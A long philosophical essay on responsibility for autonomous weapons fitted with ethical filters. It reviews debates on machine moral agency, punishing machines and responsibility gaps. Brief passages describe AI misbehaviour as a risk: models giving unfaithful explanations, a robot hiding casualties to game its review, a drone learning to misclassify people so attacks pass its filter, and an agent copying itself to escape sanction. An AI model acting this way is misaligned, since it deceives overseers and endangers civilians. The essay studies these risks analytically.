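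The 2009 governor fails these tests even if we leave consciousness aside, and Hills's last ability is enough to show this. The governor's rule about landmarks protected a funeral in a cemetery but would not have protected the same funeral in an open field. Anyone who understood the first case would connect it with the second.

A filter built on a current language model would probably make the connection. It could generate an explanation that the mourners matter more than the cemetery, rephrase it and apply it to a burial at sea. Several of Hills's abilities consist in giving, following and adapting explanations, which such models do constantly. So some of what philosophers said about machines in 2011 or 2015 no longer holds for the best of them. The small language model in the 2026 governor lacks these abilities, since it only sorts descriptions into safe and unsafe. A filter that reasoned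 in this way would clearly be an explicit ethical agent on Moor's scale, and Wallach and Allen would have to rate its moral sensitivity well above that of Arkin's filter.

Semler is more cautious about existing systems. Some of them already use moral concepts accurately, but Semler does not claim that they possess those concepts, rules out simple chatbots as moral agents and sees "a long road ahead". Responsiveness to reasons is the harder capacity to establish, because a fluent explanation may have little to do with the decision it explains. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" for new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern. A filter that worked like this would resemble MacIntosh's coin-flipping judge, because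 it could (for example) explain its decision to spare the mourners by the fact that they were mourning when the actual cause might have been the time of day.

Engineers could test for this by changing one morally relevant fact at a time, such as whether the soldiers are armed, and then one irrelevant fact, such as the color of the trucks. If only the relevant changes altered the decision across a wide range of unfamiliar cases, that would be evidence that the weapon's decisions are controlled by reasons, as Semler requires. But Semler concedes that philosophers who tie responsibility to emotions such as guilt and resentment will not accept an agent that feels nothing. Semler also concedes that the case for moral understanding without consciousness is partly speculative, because no such being exists yet.

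Even if a weapon could be made a moral agent, the army that paid for it might not want it. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) distinguishes an autonomous weapon, which works out how to do what its operators want, from a machine with autonomy, which could reflect on its instructions and disagree with them. An autonomous weapon is not a full ethical agent, because its programming binds it. A machine with autonomy might be one, but Bellaby thinks this would make it too unpredictable to use as a weapon. If it was open to moral reasons, it might turn on its own side during a massacre, as Thompson did. Most commanders would rather have the governor, because such a machine might also turn on them after the enemy sent it a clever argument.

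## Could the weapon itself be blamed or punished?

If a weapon were a moral agent, people could fairly blame it for an atrocity, and many would also want to punish it. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, starts from punishment instead and argues that a machine cannot be morally responsible because nobody could punish it.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has not mistaken them for anything else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or perhaps it is avenging other robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow thinks it may be unfair to blame the designers or the commanding officer for a decision that the machine made for itself, which leaves only the machine. The argument against blaming it goes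 like this:

1. Anyone who is morally responsible for a serious wrong is a fitting target of blame, and therefore of punishment.
2. Punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer.
3. No machine in the foreseeable future will be able to suffer.
4. So no machine in the foreseeable future will be morally responsible for a serious wrong.

The first premise does not require that anyone be able to carry out the punishment. A murderer who dies before trial was still responsible, because punishment would have been appropriate.

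An army could lock up a robot, send electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it. Sparrow replies that this might satisfy a desire for revenge without being punishment. In his test, people punish a robotic aircraft for dropping a bomb, then learn that another aircraft dropped it. If the machine could really suffer, they would feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it something, but nobody feels that way about a robot whose gears grind for lack of oil.

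Sparrow argues that building a machine that passed this test would defeat the weapon's purpose of keeping soldiers from dying, because "our machines would have become our soldiers". This part of the argument is less convincing. Armies already send people who can suffer into battle, and Zając points out in *Punishing Robots* that they may want autonomous weapons for other reasons, such as greater precision and fewer civilian deaths. An army might still have good reason to send a machine that could suffer, but could no longer treat it as expendable.

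Even if a weapon could suffer, that would not be enough to make it responsible. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who suffer and make their own choices but are not fit for punishment because they cannot understand how the punishment connects with what they did. Giving the ethical governor something like pain would therefore not make it fit for punishment.

### Punishing a weapon and retuning it

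The second premise depends on what punishment is for. In a footnote, Sparrow concedes that suffering may not be necessary if the aim is to reform offenders. Suffering matters most if the aim is to give wrongdoers what they deserve.

The governor has nothing to lose, so nobody can give it what it deserves in this sense. The ethical adaptor looks more promising, since it takes a robot's weapons away after a bad attack. But Arkin and colleagues designed its "guilt" to respond only to unintended effects, so it would not respond to a massacre that Sparrow's aircraft had correctly forecast. People who base punishment on desert would punish that deliberate killing most severely.

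Suppose a drone shoots a farmer, and engineers respond by raising the certainty it needs before firing from 0.9 to 0.95. The drone will now fire less readily, as a soldier might after a year in a military prison. But the engineers would have made the same change if they had found the fault in a simulation before the drone shot anyone. They would also change every other drone of that model, even though those drones had shot nobody.

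Jailing a whole battalion for one soldier's crime would be unjust to the others. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) raises a similar objection to punishing an entire AI model, which would also affect "innocent" copies, and doubts that anyone knows what punishing a bodiless agent would mean. The first objection does not apply to a software update, because retuning is justified by what a weapon is likely to do next, while punishment also requires a past wrong and must fall on whoever committed it.

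### Deterring a machine

Zając accepts that a machine without feelings cannot receive retribution, but argues that the other aims of punishment do not require suffering. An army can incapacitate a robot by switching it off, and rehabilitate it by reprogramming or retraining it. Deterrence is harder, since people fear prison largely because it is unpleasant, but Zając thinks threatening an agent's goals would work just as well. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly describes AI agents in general as goal-oriented in a purely behavioral sense, without fear or satisfaction.

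Zając illustrates this with a robot ordered to clear a house of armed opponents. If the order adds "without killing any unarmed humans", a robot that understands it and has no other purpose will not kill them, because it would then fail. If the order instead allows up to three such deaths, the robot still has a reason to avoid each one, since it may need the allowance later. In a third version, if any unarmed person dies, there is a 90% chance that a reviewer will declare the mission a failure.

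We can work out how strongly the third order deters. Let *p* be the robot's chance of clearing the house if it spares an unarmed person, and *q* its chance if it kills them. Killing improves its prospects only if:

0.1 × q > p

If killing would guarantee that the robot clears the house, it will kill only when its chance of clearing the house without killing is below 10%, Zając's figure. If killing would raise its chance only to 50%, the cutoff falls to 5%.

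This strongly deters the robot from killing one unarmed person but not from killing more, because it already faces the full penalty after the first death. A separate penalty for each death would fix this. Zając acknowledges a related problem with the order that allows three deaths. In a house with four rooms and three civilians in each, a robot that has cleared three rooms without hurting anyone could throw grenades into the last one and still obey the order. Zając concludes that a human should keep updating the orders wherever possible.

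The robot might also try to get a good review without earning it. Zając doubts that tampering would be a serious danger at the level of AI envisioned. But a machine that can predict a reviewer's verdict may also be able to predict that hiding casualties would improve that verdict.

A filter could enforce the first order with a prohibition and the second with a counter. This would prevent killings without deterring anything, because a filter has no goal that a penalty could frustrate. The controller might have one, but in the 2009 prototype it proposed attacking every enemy it identified. Zając writes that machines too simple to tell armed people from unarmed ones "cannot be deterred any more than grenades can be", and that their commanders bear the full blame. The governor is no easier to deter, although it can draw finer distinctions than those machines can.

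Zając therefore shows that a machine might be controllable without being able to suffer, but not that it would be responsible for anything. Sparrow wanted someone to be responsible, out of respect for the dead. Zając answers that the laws of war exist to limit harm, not to deliver "cosmic justice", and that nations often give up retribution for the sake of peace, as the Allies did when they granted immunity to Emperor Hirohito. But victims can still name and blame someone who receives an amnesty, and Sparrow worries that an autonomous weapon would leave them nobody to name. Zając argues more convincingly that if an autonomous weapon really did save many lives, the lack of anyone to punish would be a poor reason not to use it.

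### Robots that learn from blame

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley argues that some future robots would deserve blame and that there could be reasons to punish them.

These robots would learn from experience. Cogley rules out "static, rule-following programs" because they cope badly with human behavior; even self-checkout machines need a person nearby to handle unusual cases. Since the robots would sometimes do wrong, they would need what Cogley calls "machine guilt". A robot with machine guilt would represent that it had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, then change how it evaluates its possible actions, all without needing to feel pain. Cogley also assumes that the robots' moral abilities would be limited to their military role, so armies would not owe them the protection that they owe human soldiers. If such a robot could be responsible, it would avoid both halves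 of Sparrow's dilemma.

Cogley thinks someone deserves blame when blame can serve its usual purposes, which include marking an act as wrong and getting the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. A robot could acknowledge a wrong by telling its critics that it was revising its values in response.

A spam filter can do something similar. It adjusts itself when a user moves a message out of the junk folder, and its designers could easily make it treat some errors as more serious and display an apology. But nobody thinks the filter deserves blame for hiding a job offer. Cogley could fairly reply that a spam filter does not make moral distinctions or act intentionally. In that case, though, the argument for blaming the robot rests mainly on those abilities, and machine guilt adds little to it.

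Cogley grants that harmless treatment is not strictly punishment, and so uses "punishment*" for destroying or disabling a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. This could teach the robot and others what not to do, deter them, and restore trust. If people accept the pain of human punishment only because it is needed for these benefits, getting the benefits without pain is an improvement. If they want the pain for its own sake, Cogley thinks they should question how they punish humans.

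Cogley points out a weakness in the argument from reform. Designers could make a robot revise its values as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. This would teach the robot as much as punishment would, with fewer drawbacks, so they would have no need to punish it. Destroying the robot would teach it nothing. Punishment may have a place in reforming people because nobody can simply edit their values the way engineers can edit a robot's.

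The remaining reason to punish a weapon is to express blame. Cogley argues that punishing a robot for a war crime would show the enemy that the army takes their lives seriously. It might, since condemnation can be meant for people other than the wrongdoer. Cogley mentions that medieval courts executed pigs for murder, and the neighbors may well have understood the message. But an army could send a clearer message by publishing an investigation and compensating the victim's family. Scrapping a drone costs the army only the price of the drone, and the family may reasonably think that this is too little.

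### Would a weapon with a filter qualify?

Sparrow, Zając and Cogley are all writing about machines far more capable than the 2009 prototype.

| | The machine in question | Does a weapon with the 2009 governor qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Acts on "beliefs", "desires" and "values" that it can revise through experience, and is sometimes unpredictable | No, because it applies fixed rules that people wrote |
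| Zając | Understands orders with several conditions and plans ahead to avoid failing them | No, because it does not weigh what an attack would cost its mission |
| Cogley | Learns, makes moral distinctions within its role, and changes in response to blame | No, because criticism does not change its rules |

The ethical adaptor comes closer to Cogley's machine guilt, but it only switches weapons off and does not change what the robot classifies as wrong. Cogley says the argument does not cover current or likely near-future weapons. A filter built on a language model that engineers regularly retrained on criticism might be a better candidate, though someone would still have to show that moral considerations controlled its decisions.

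*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) summarizes a lower bar set by the legal scholar Ying Hu. To be criminally liable, a robot must at least be able to make nontrivial moral decisions, communicate them to humans, and act without immediate human supervision. A weapon with the governor arguably meets all three conditions, since it judges whether civilian harm is acceptable, reports which rule blocked an attack, and can fire by itself. Hu draws on how the law already treats corporations. A legislature could make a weapon criminally liable in the same way, but this would not make the weapon understand its crime.

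### Who gains when the machine takes the blame

Abbott and Sarch describe Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program spent $100 in bitcoin each week on an online marketplace. In 2015 it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police took it into custody. They later returned it to its creators with everything except the drugs. The program could not experience custody as punishment, and the important decision was whether to prosecute the people responsible for it.

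Abbott and Sarch think there is a coherent case for punishing AI, because punishment could deter others and express condemnation. They still reject the idea because it would require radical legal changes and might lead people to grant AI rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, and perhaps expanded civil liability.

Blaming the weapon could also protect the people responsible for it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that making AI systems legal persons could shield manufacturers and users, and leave victims to sue defendants that own nothing. Mandatory insurance could compensate the victims, but it would not make anyone explain the attack. Punishment might not last, either. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) says an AI agent could escape a sanction by copying itself and obtaining new credentials. If a filter were punished,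 the army could quickly install the same software on another drone.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher worries that companies might design civilian robots to draw blame away from themselves. It is unclear how well this would work. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people were not satisfied with fines for banks and wanted individual bankers to suffer too. But most participants in a survey reported in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) wanted to punish AI systems and robots even if doing so would achieve neither deterrence nor retribution.

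Blaming a machine does not logically excuse anyone, and Cogley would also punish any programmers or commanders who had acted wrongly. But an army usually investigates itself, and a filter could give it a convenient reason to stop investigating. After the bombing in the adaptor's test scenario, an army could truthfully announce that the helicopter had registered guilt and lost the use of its bombs, without saying who had drawn the kill zone or decided how much civilian harm to accept for the target.

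## Does a weapon that acts on a filter leave nobody responsible?

If a weapon cannot bear the blame for a wrongful killing, either some person deserves it or nobody does. The argument that nobody deserves the blame began with ordinary machines.

### From learning machines to weapons

People usually divide responsibility for a machine between its maker and its user. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), traces this division to control. The maker transfers control to the user by describing in an operating manual what the machine will do in normal use. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible because everyone knows how candles burn, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible because you had no reason to expect it.

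Sometimes nobody is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is to blame for such an accident and that society shares the cost.

Matthias then imagines a vehicle that learns. It films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. The vehicle falls into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer wrote a sensible algorithm, but the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. Similarly, an elevator that learns the traffic in an office tower might leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor. Machines that learn by trial and error have to make errors, so an error no longer shows that somebody did a bad job. Matthias concludes that nobody has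 enough control over a growing class of machines to be responsible for what they do.

Sparrow applied this argument to war, but with a more demanding idea of autonomy, for which unpredictability alone is not enough. Artillery shells sometimes land in the wrong place, and the officer who ordered the barrage is still responsible. Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers is different because the aircraft has correctly identified them as surrendering and has its own reasons for killing them.

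The designers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the buyers accepted the risk. Sparrow mainly argues that a machine that learns and forms its own aims can make choices that its designers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming the designers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

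Sparrow argues that blaming the commanding officer, who also knew the aircraft might go wrong and sent it anyway, treats a supposedly smart weapon like a dumb one. The officer's orders influence what the aircraft does but don't determine it. The more the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices.

The whole argument goes like this:

1. An army may use a weapon only if there is typically someone whom others can fairly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
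2. People are responsible for a choice only if they controlled it.
3. If a weapon chooses its targets for reasons of its own, its designers and commander do not control the choice.
4. The weapon is not responsible either, because nobody could punish it.
5. So nobody is responsible for the deaths that result from its choices.
6. So an army may not use it.

### What a filter changes

A filter matters most to the third premise. Sparrow's aircraft acts on its own reasons, while the ethical governor applies rules that people wrote. Suppose the aircraft had carried a governor that prohibited attacks on people who have surrendered. The aircraft had classified the soldiers correctly, so a working governor would have blocked the attack, whatever the aircraft's reasons for proposing it. Nobody would have died, so Sparrow's case would have involved no responsibility gap.

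*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) distinguishes errors of intent, in which a weapon selects a target it has classified as illegitimate, from errors of belief, in which it misclassifies an illegitimate target as legitimate. A filter is good at stopping the first kind but much worse at stopping the second, because it relies on the weapon's mistaken description of the scene.

The tighter the filter, the less an attack is the machine's own choice. If you tell a painter to use any color except black, the color of your kitchen is mostly the painter's choice. If you say "white or cream" and it comes out cream, the choice is partly yours. A filter with one rule about hospitals is like the first instruction. Arkin's 2009 design is closer to the second, because every attack has to match an order, violate no prohibition and stay within a limit on damage. The machine still chooses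 which convoy to hit and when, but people have already decided that convoys in that area are targets.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree that a robot with limits of this kind falls outside Sparrow's problem. They count this against Arkin's approach because it avoids the philosophical challenge instead of answering it. That objection is reasonable in a philosophical debate, but an army deciding whether to install a filter should see avoiding the challenge as an advantage.

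A filter with written rules also makes it harder to plead ignorance. Matthias contrasts symbolic programs, whose rules people can inspect and correct, with neural networks, which nobody can read this way. (Researchers can now interpret parts of some networks, but not well enough to replace them with a list of rules.) The governor's constraints are symbolic, so someone could have read them before the mission and worked out what they allowed.

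### Three ways to fail

A weapon with a filter can still kill people it should have spared. Whether anybody is to blame depends on what went wrong.

Suppose the rule was wrong because the people who wrote the constraints protected soldiers who wave a white flag but forgot those who surrender without one. The drone's sensors record the scene accurately, but no prohibition applies, so the drone bombs a column of men who have laid down their rifles. There is almost no basis here for saying that the machine made its own choice, since it did what the rules allowed and anyone could have found the omission. If the people who wrote the rules were careless, they deserve blame. If even careful experts could have made the same mistake, perhaps nobody does, but the same could happen with written orders to human soldiers.

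Now suppose the rule was right, but in low evening sun the software classified the men's empty hands as holding weapons. Neither a person nor the drone decided to attack surrendering men, but people did decide how certain the drone had to be before firing, how to test it and where to send it. If tests had revealed a problem with low sun and the commander launched the drone at dusk anyway, the commander is to blame. If thorough tests had found nothing, the case is closer to the builder's gate whose latch snapped because of a hidden flaw. In *Lethal Military Robots*, Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) cite a robotic gun in South Africa that malfunctioned in 2007, killing nine soldiers and injuring fourteen. They doubt that a commander deserves blame for a malfunction of this kind.

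In the third failure, the controller has learned its own tactics. Suppose it learned in simulations to stop convoys by bombing them as they pass beneath a loose hillside. On a real mission, it waits until a convoy is below one and then bombs it. The trucks are a lawful target. The filter's damage estimate covers only the blast, so it includes no civilians. The bomb sets off a landslide that buries a village.

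Nobody wrote this tactic or could have found it by reading the rules. Royakkers and Olsthoorn point out that even a robot that learns stays within limits set by its initial programming, but those limits do not make its behavior foreseeable. Chess programs, for example, still surprise the people who wrote them, even though the rules of chess determine every legal move.

In a worse case, the filter could help cause the mistake it was supposed to prevent. If engineers trained the drone's perception and tactics together, and rewarded it for attacks that got past the filter, it might learn to classify surrendering men as armed. Engineers can reduce this risk by training the perception separately, so anyone who knew of the danger and ignored it would struggle to blame the machine.

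The landslide resembles Matthias's Mars vehicle more than Sparrow's aircraft. The controller did not weigh the villagers' lives against the convoy, because its calculations did not include the village. So the attack was not the machine's own act in Sparrow's sense, but no human controlled the tactic either. A machine whose behavior nobody understood may be enough to satisfy the third premise, which does not require the machine to have its own reasons.

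### Responsibility for taking the risk

Perhaps people can be responsible for a particular attack without controlling it. Miller (2025) blames leaders who knowingly or carelessly deploy an unpredictable weapon, and holds that designers, manufacturers and operators who knew of the danger share the responsibility. For Miller, this responsibility is joint, so each person is responsible for their own contribution and, together with the others, for the outcome.

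Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him to support Miller's view of leaders. Sparrow stresses that commanders do not fully control these children, but Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in and around Uganda, is plainly responsible for the people they killed. Giving someone a dangerous tool that they are not competent to use is negligent, as it would be for a driving instructor to hand a learner the car keys and stay at home. Kony's guilt is easier to see because he wanted people to die, but the instructor would still be to blame for a crash without wanting anyone to die.

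Miller does not think unpredictability rules out every learning weapon. The danger may be small if the weapon has a short range and a small warhead, if no civilians are nearby, and if it cannot learn during a mission. Switching off learning during the mission would not have saved the village, though, because it would not have revealed behavior the controller had already learned.

A more general difficulty is that everybody who uses a machine knows it might go wrong. Drivers know that their brakes might fail, but we don't blame them for a failure if they have maintained the car properly. Similarly, if a commander had good evidence that a drone was safe enough and that the mission was worth the remaining risk, sending it may have been the right decision, and it is hard to see how the commander could deserve blame for that. Miller's view therefore works well for reckless deployments but leaves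 careful ones unsettled.

Himmelreich gives a more precise account of what a commander controls. Roughly, a commander controls whether something happens if there is an order such that:

- if the commander gave the order, it would happen; and
- if the commander did not give the order, it would not happen.

Both conditions must hold in the actual situation and in all relevantly similar ones. A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a particular compound therefore controls whether it bombs the compound. If the commander instead tells the drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, the commander does not control which target it bombs, because in a similar situation it might have bombed another or none. But the commander does control the broader matter of whether a drone that might bomb targets is flying over the region.

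Himmelreich argues that control over a risk can be enough for responsibility. For example, a killer might start a machine that will kill one of his two captives at random. He cannot control which one dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

But the killer's machine was certain to kill someone, and he had no good reason to start it. A better comparison is between two commanders who send identical drones on identical patrols after the same careful tests. One drone returns without hurting anyone, while the other buries the village. Both commanders controlled the same risk. If responsibility depends on control, they are equally responsible, and neither is responsible for the village in particular.

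Himmelreich largely accepts this. The commander is responsible for taking the risk, even if not for "the bombing as such", and may be answerable without being blameworthy. Suppose the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The head must explain the decision, and perhaps apologize, even if it was a good one. The yard manager was in the same position after the dog bite. Himmelreich therefore shows that somebody can be accountable for the landslide, but not that anybody is to blame.

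A filter strengthens this reply because it narrows what an order might lead to. If a drone may attack only tanks and small convoys in two marked zones, the commander has much more direct control over the attack. We can also reasonably expect the commander to have checked what else is in those zones, including villages below unstable hillsides.

### The weapon as a tool

Schieman thinks armies already know how to handle responsibility for weapons that act on a filter, because such weapons are tools. In the late 1970s the US Navy introduced Captor, an underwater mine that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Like any such system, it would sometimes make mistakes. The Navy was responsible for laying the mines where they were unlikely to sink an oil tanker, and for using them only when there was good reason to sink submarines.

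The same reasoning applies to human subordinates. Schieman discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but his superiors left him armed and on duty. Schieman argues that they deserve blame too, because they should have known he could not be trusted to tell combatants from civilians. A commander who deploys a machine with no moral understanding has a similar duty to know its limits.

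But the blame that Green's superiors deserve is additional to his. If we replace Green with a machine, their share stays the same and nobody bears his. Sparrow worries about that missing share.

The best answer available to Schieman is that a tool has no share of the blame. Nobody asks who should bear the torpedo's share. This seems right for Captor and for a drone that only carries out orders within a tight filter, but less obviously right for what Schieman calls the "liminal case", a machine that behaves so intelligently that people credit it with a moral sense it lacks. Schieman would treat such machines somewhat like teenagers, whom the law allows to do only some adult things, and would give them less freedom than they seem able to handle. A tight filter is one way to limit that freedom.

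Green's superiors also had plenty of warning. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a weapon acting at machine speed may give its commander no warning before it does harm. In the landslide case, the commander might not know anything was wrong until the landslide happened.

Schieman is prepared to accept some unfairness to commanders, writing "so much the worse for fairness". Armies may have good reasons to hold officers to a standard that is sometimes unfair, since doing so encourages officers to be careful. But a responsibility gap exists because nobody deserves the blame, so blaming someone who doesn't deserve it cannot close the gap.

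### Signing for the weapon in advance

Champagne and Tonkens try to make the burden fair by asking for consent. Before any robots are used in war, a president or senior general would sign a "blank check", accepting the blame for whatever the robots do. The signer need not have caused the robots' actions in any other way. They admit that this looks like scapegoating, but argue that the signer, unlike a scapegoat, chooses to accept the risk in return for the prestige of high office. A ship's captain makes a similar bargain by accepting blame for what the ship's officers do. Champagne and Tonkens conclude that if nobody is willing to sign, the robots should not be deployed.

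This has practical advantages. A general who might go to prison over a weapon will probably want to see its test results, and victims would know whom to name in a complaint.

But consent can transfer a punishment without transferring guilt. Suppose a court lets a mother freely choose to serve her son's prison sentence. She may suffer more than he would have, but she is still innocent of his crime. Champagne and Tonkens expect critics to insist that people are responsible only for what they help to cause, and they reply that we can abandon this requirement. But the mother would be just as innocent if she had helped to cause the crime by unknowingly driving her son to the bank he robbed. People deserve blame for faults such as cruelty or carelessness, and signing an agreement is not in itself a fault. If the general signed without checking whether the weapon was safe, that is a fault, but then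 Miller's argument already explains why the general is to blame.

So signing the blank check makes a particular person accountable, in that they must explain the killing and bear the consequences, but it does not make them morally responsible. A filter would make the arrangement fairer, because the signer could read the rules, the list of targets and the limits on damage before signing.

### Failures that are nobody's fault

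Simpson and Müller accept that some robot killings may be nobody's fault and argue that the weapons may be permissible anyway. They begin with the example of a bridge collapse. If a bridge marked for five tons collapses because someone drives a seven-ton truck over it, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector as well. But if it collapses in a flood so severe that it happens only once in 300 years, and making the bridge strong enough to survive would have wasted money that people needed for other things, nobody did anything wrong.

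Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system ought to have its "tolerance level". It depends on what the system is for, how much greater reliability would cost, and who would suffer from a failure. If everyone has met this standard, nobody is to blame for the failures that still occur, but somebody may still owe compensation for them. For example, a drug company may have to compensate a patient who has a rare side effect, even if it was right to sell the drug.

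In war, the people who bear the risk are often enemy civilians, who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions. Let r₁ be the risk that civilians face from an army of human soldiers, and r₂ the risk they face from an army that also uses robots. Then:

- r₂ must be lower than r₁; and
- r₂ must be as low as the technology allows.

They use invented policies, each applying to a population of 20 million people, to show why the total number of deaths is not all that matters.

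| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Endanger some people to protect the rest | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Reduce everyone's risk, but unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

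The third policy saves more lives than the second, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die so that others can be safer. The contrast between these two policies comes from the philosopher James Lenman. Simpson and Müller think accurate robots would be like the fourth policy. The soldiers who stay at home would face no risk from combat, and enemy civilians would face less than before. The civilians would still gain, though they might wish they had gained as much as the soldiers.

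This comparison depends on every civilian benefiting, and an average can hide the fact that some do not. Suppose a district has 1,000 civilians, including 50 shepherds who carry long sticks. Human soldiers would kill 4% of the civilians, whatever they carried, so 40 would die, including two shepherds. Drones would kill only 20 civilians, all of them shepherds, because the software confuses sticks with rifles. The drones halve the number of deaths, but a shepherd's risk rises from 4% to 40%. For the shepherds, this is the third policy. A regulator who follows Simpson and Müller's reasoning should therefore demand error rates for different groups of civilians as well as an overall rate.

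The comparison also holds the number of wars fixed. If robots make it easier to start a war, civilians could be safer in each battle and still be worse off overall. Simpson and Müller recognize this as a serious objection that their two conditions do not answer.

Their account explains most of the failures that a filter leaves behind:

| What failed | Who is to blame, if anyone | When nobody is to blame |
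|---|---|---|
| A rule | Those who wrote or approved it carelessly | Careful experts could have made the same mistake |
| The perception | Those who tested it badly, set the threshold too low, or used it where they knew it was unreliable | The weapon met the right standard, and this was one of the errors that remained |
| A learned tactic | Those who deployed it without looking hard enough for surprises | A thorough search gave no sign of the tactic |

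The first two rows contain accidents of a kind that human armies have always had. The third is the best candidate for a new responsibility gap. It is also the hardest to fit into Simpson and Müller's scheme, because people have to estimate how often a weapon will fail in order to know whether it meets its tolerance level. Tests can give a reasonable estimate for sunlight and sticks, but they are much less informative about situations that nobody thought to test.

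But this gap does not last long. After the first landslide, everyone knows that the controller may use hillsides and that the filter does not account for them. An army that sent the same drone back into the mountains the next day would have no excuse. After a dozen different surprises, the army can no longer claim that it had no reason to expect another.

### Does a gap in blame make the weapon wrong?

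Sparrow's first premise rules out weapons for which it is "typically" impossible to hold anyone responsible. It allows weapons that sometimes kill without anyone being to blame, since Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war. A weapon with a tight filter and a well-tested controller may therefore satisfy the premise, because when it kills wrongly, someone will usually have written a bad rule, tested the weapon badly or made a bad decision to send it. A weapon that chooses its own aims, or whose filter has only one or two rules, may not satisfy it.

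The reasons for the premise also go beyond blame. Sparrow argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why the deaths happened. An army can meet much of this demand even when nobody is at fault. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists four gaps described by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain a decision, no explanation from public institutions to citizens, or nobody who is able and motivated to prevent the harm. After the landslide, only the first gap needs to remain, because the army can find out what the controller did, tell the villagers' families, compensate them, and add hillsides to the filter's damage estimate.

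The fact that nobody can be blamed therefore does not seem enough to make using a weapon wrong. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem. It would be much worse if nobody could explain the killings or prevent more of them. The families could then reasonably complain that the army had kept risking their neighbors' lives with a machine it did not understand.

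Sparrow's practical argument is harder to dismiss. If nobody can identify those responsible for war crimes, nobody can prosecute them, and armies will have less reason to behave well. Blameless failures make this worse, because a careless army will want to claim that its failure was blameless. A filter can help outside investigators check that claim if the weapon records its rules and the evidence it used. They can then see whether the rule about surrender was missing or the software mistook empty hands for rifles. They will have more trouble with a learned tactic, since the filter may record only that the convoy was a lawful target and that no civilians were within range of the blast.

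## How should responsibility be divided among the people behind a filter?

Investigators can use a filter's log to see which rule allowed an attack, but they still have to work out who should be held responsible for that rule. Many people shape what a weapon with a filter does, and most of them never see the attack. Arkin and colleagues wanted these people to accept their responsibilities before the weapon took off.

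They insist that the weapon must never set its own rules aside. If a machine could ignore its rules of engagement in an emergency, nobody could say who was responsible for what it did next. Perhaps an army facing catastrophe would sometimes be justified in breaking the laws of war, as Walzer thought, but a human has to make that decision and bear the guilt.

Arkin and colleagues also consider a robot that follows an unlawful order. A soldier who does so may have a defense, unless the soldier knew the order was unlawful or any person of ordinary sense would have known. A robot that doesn't learn has only the "beliefs" people gave it, and anyone can inspect them. Arkin and colleagues conclude that responsibility returns to those who designed, deployed and commanded the robot, because they controlled its "beliefs". This argument is persuasive for the governor's written rules, but the people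 who designed, deployed and commanded a drone could number several hundred, and their roles differed.

### The responsibility advisor

The responsibility advisor is software that an operator has to get through before a mission can start. The prototype works in five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. The software checks these against a central database.
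2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved. They can read its history and rehearse it in simulation.
3. The software displays the mission's obligations to fire, one at a time and in plain language. The operator must accept each one. After each, the software shows related cases from the news, with the laws that applied.
4. The software displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator must accept these too.
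5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission. The software then passes the rules to the ethical governor.

The obligations get the most attention because only they can authorize the weapon to kill. The design also requires explanations of how the weapon identifies targets, why attacking them is a military necessity, and how it judges proportionality. It can show what ethicists thought of similar past missions.

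In the full design, operators accept responsibility, but the person who writes a rule of engagement also has to accept responsibility for it, as does the person who translates it into code. Arkin and colleagues stress the translation because badly worded rules have contributed to unlawful killings by human soldiers.

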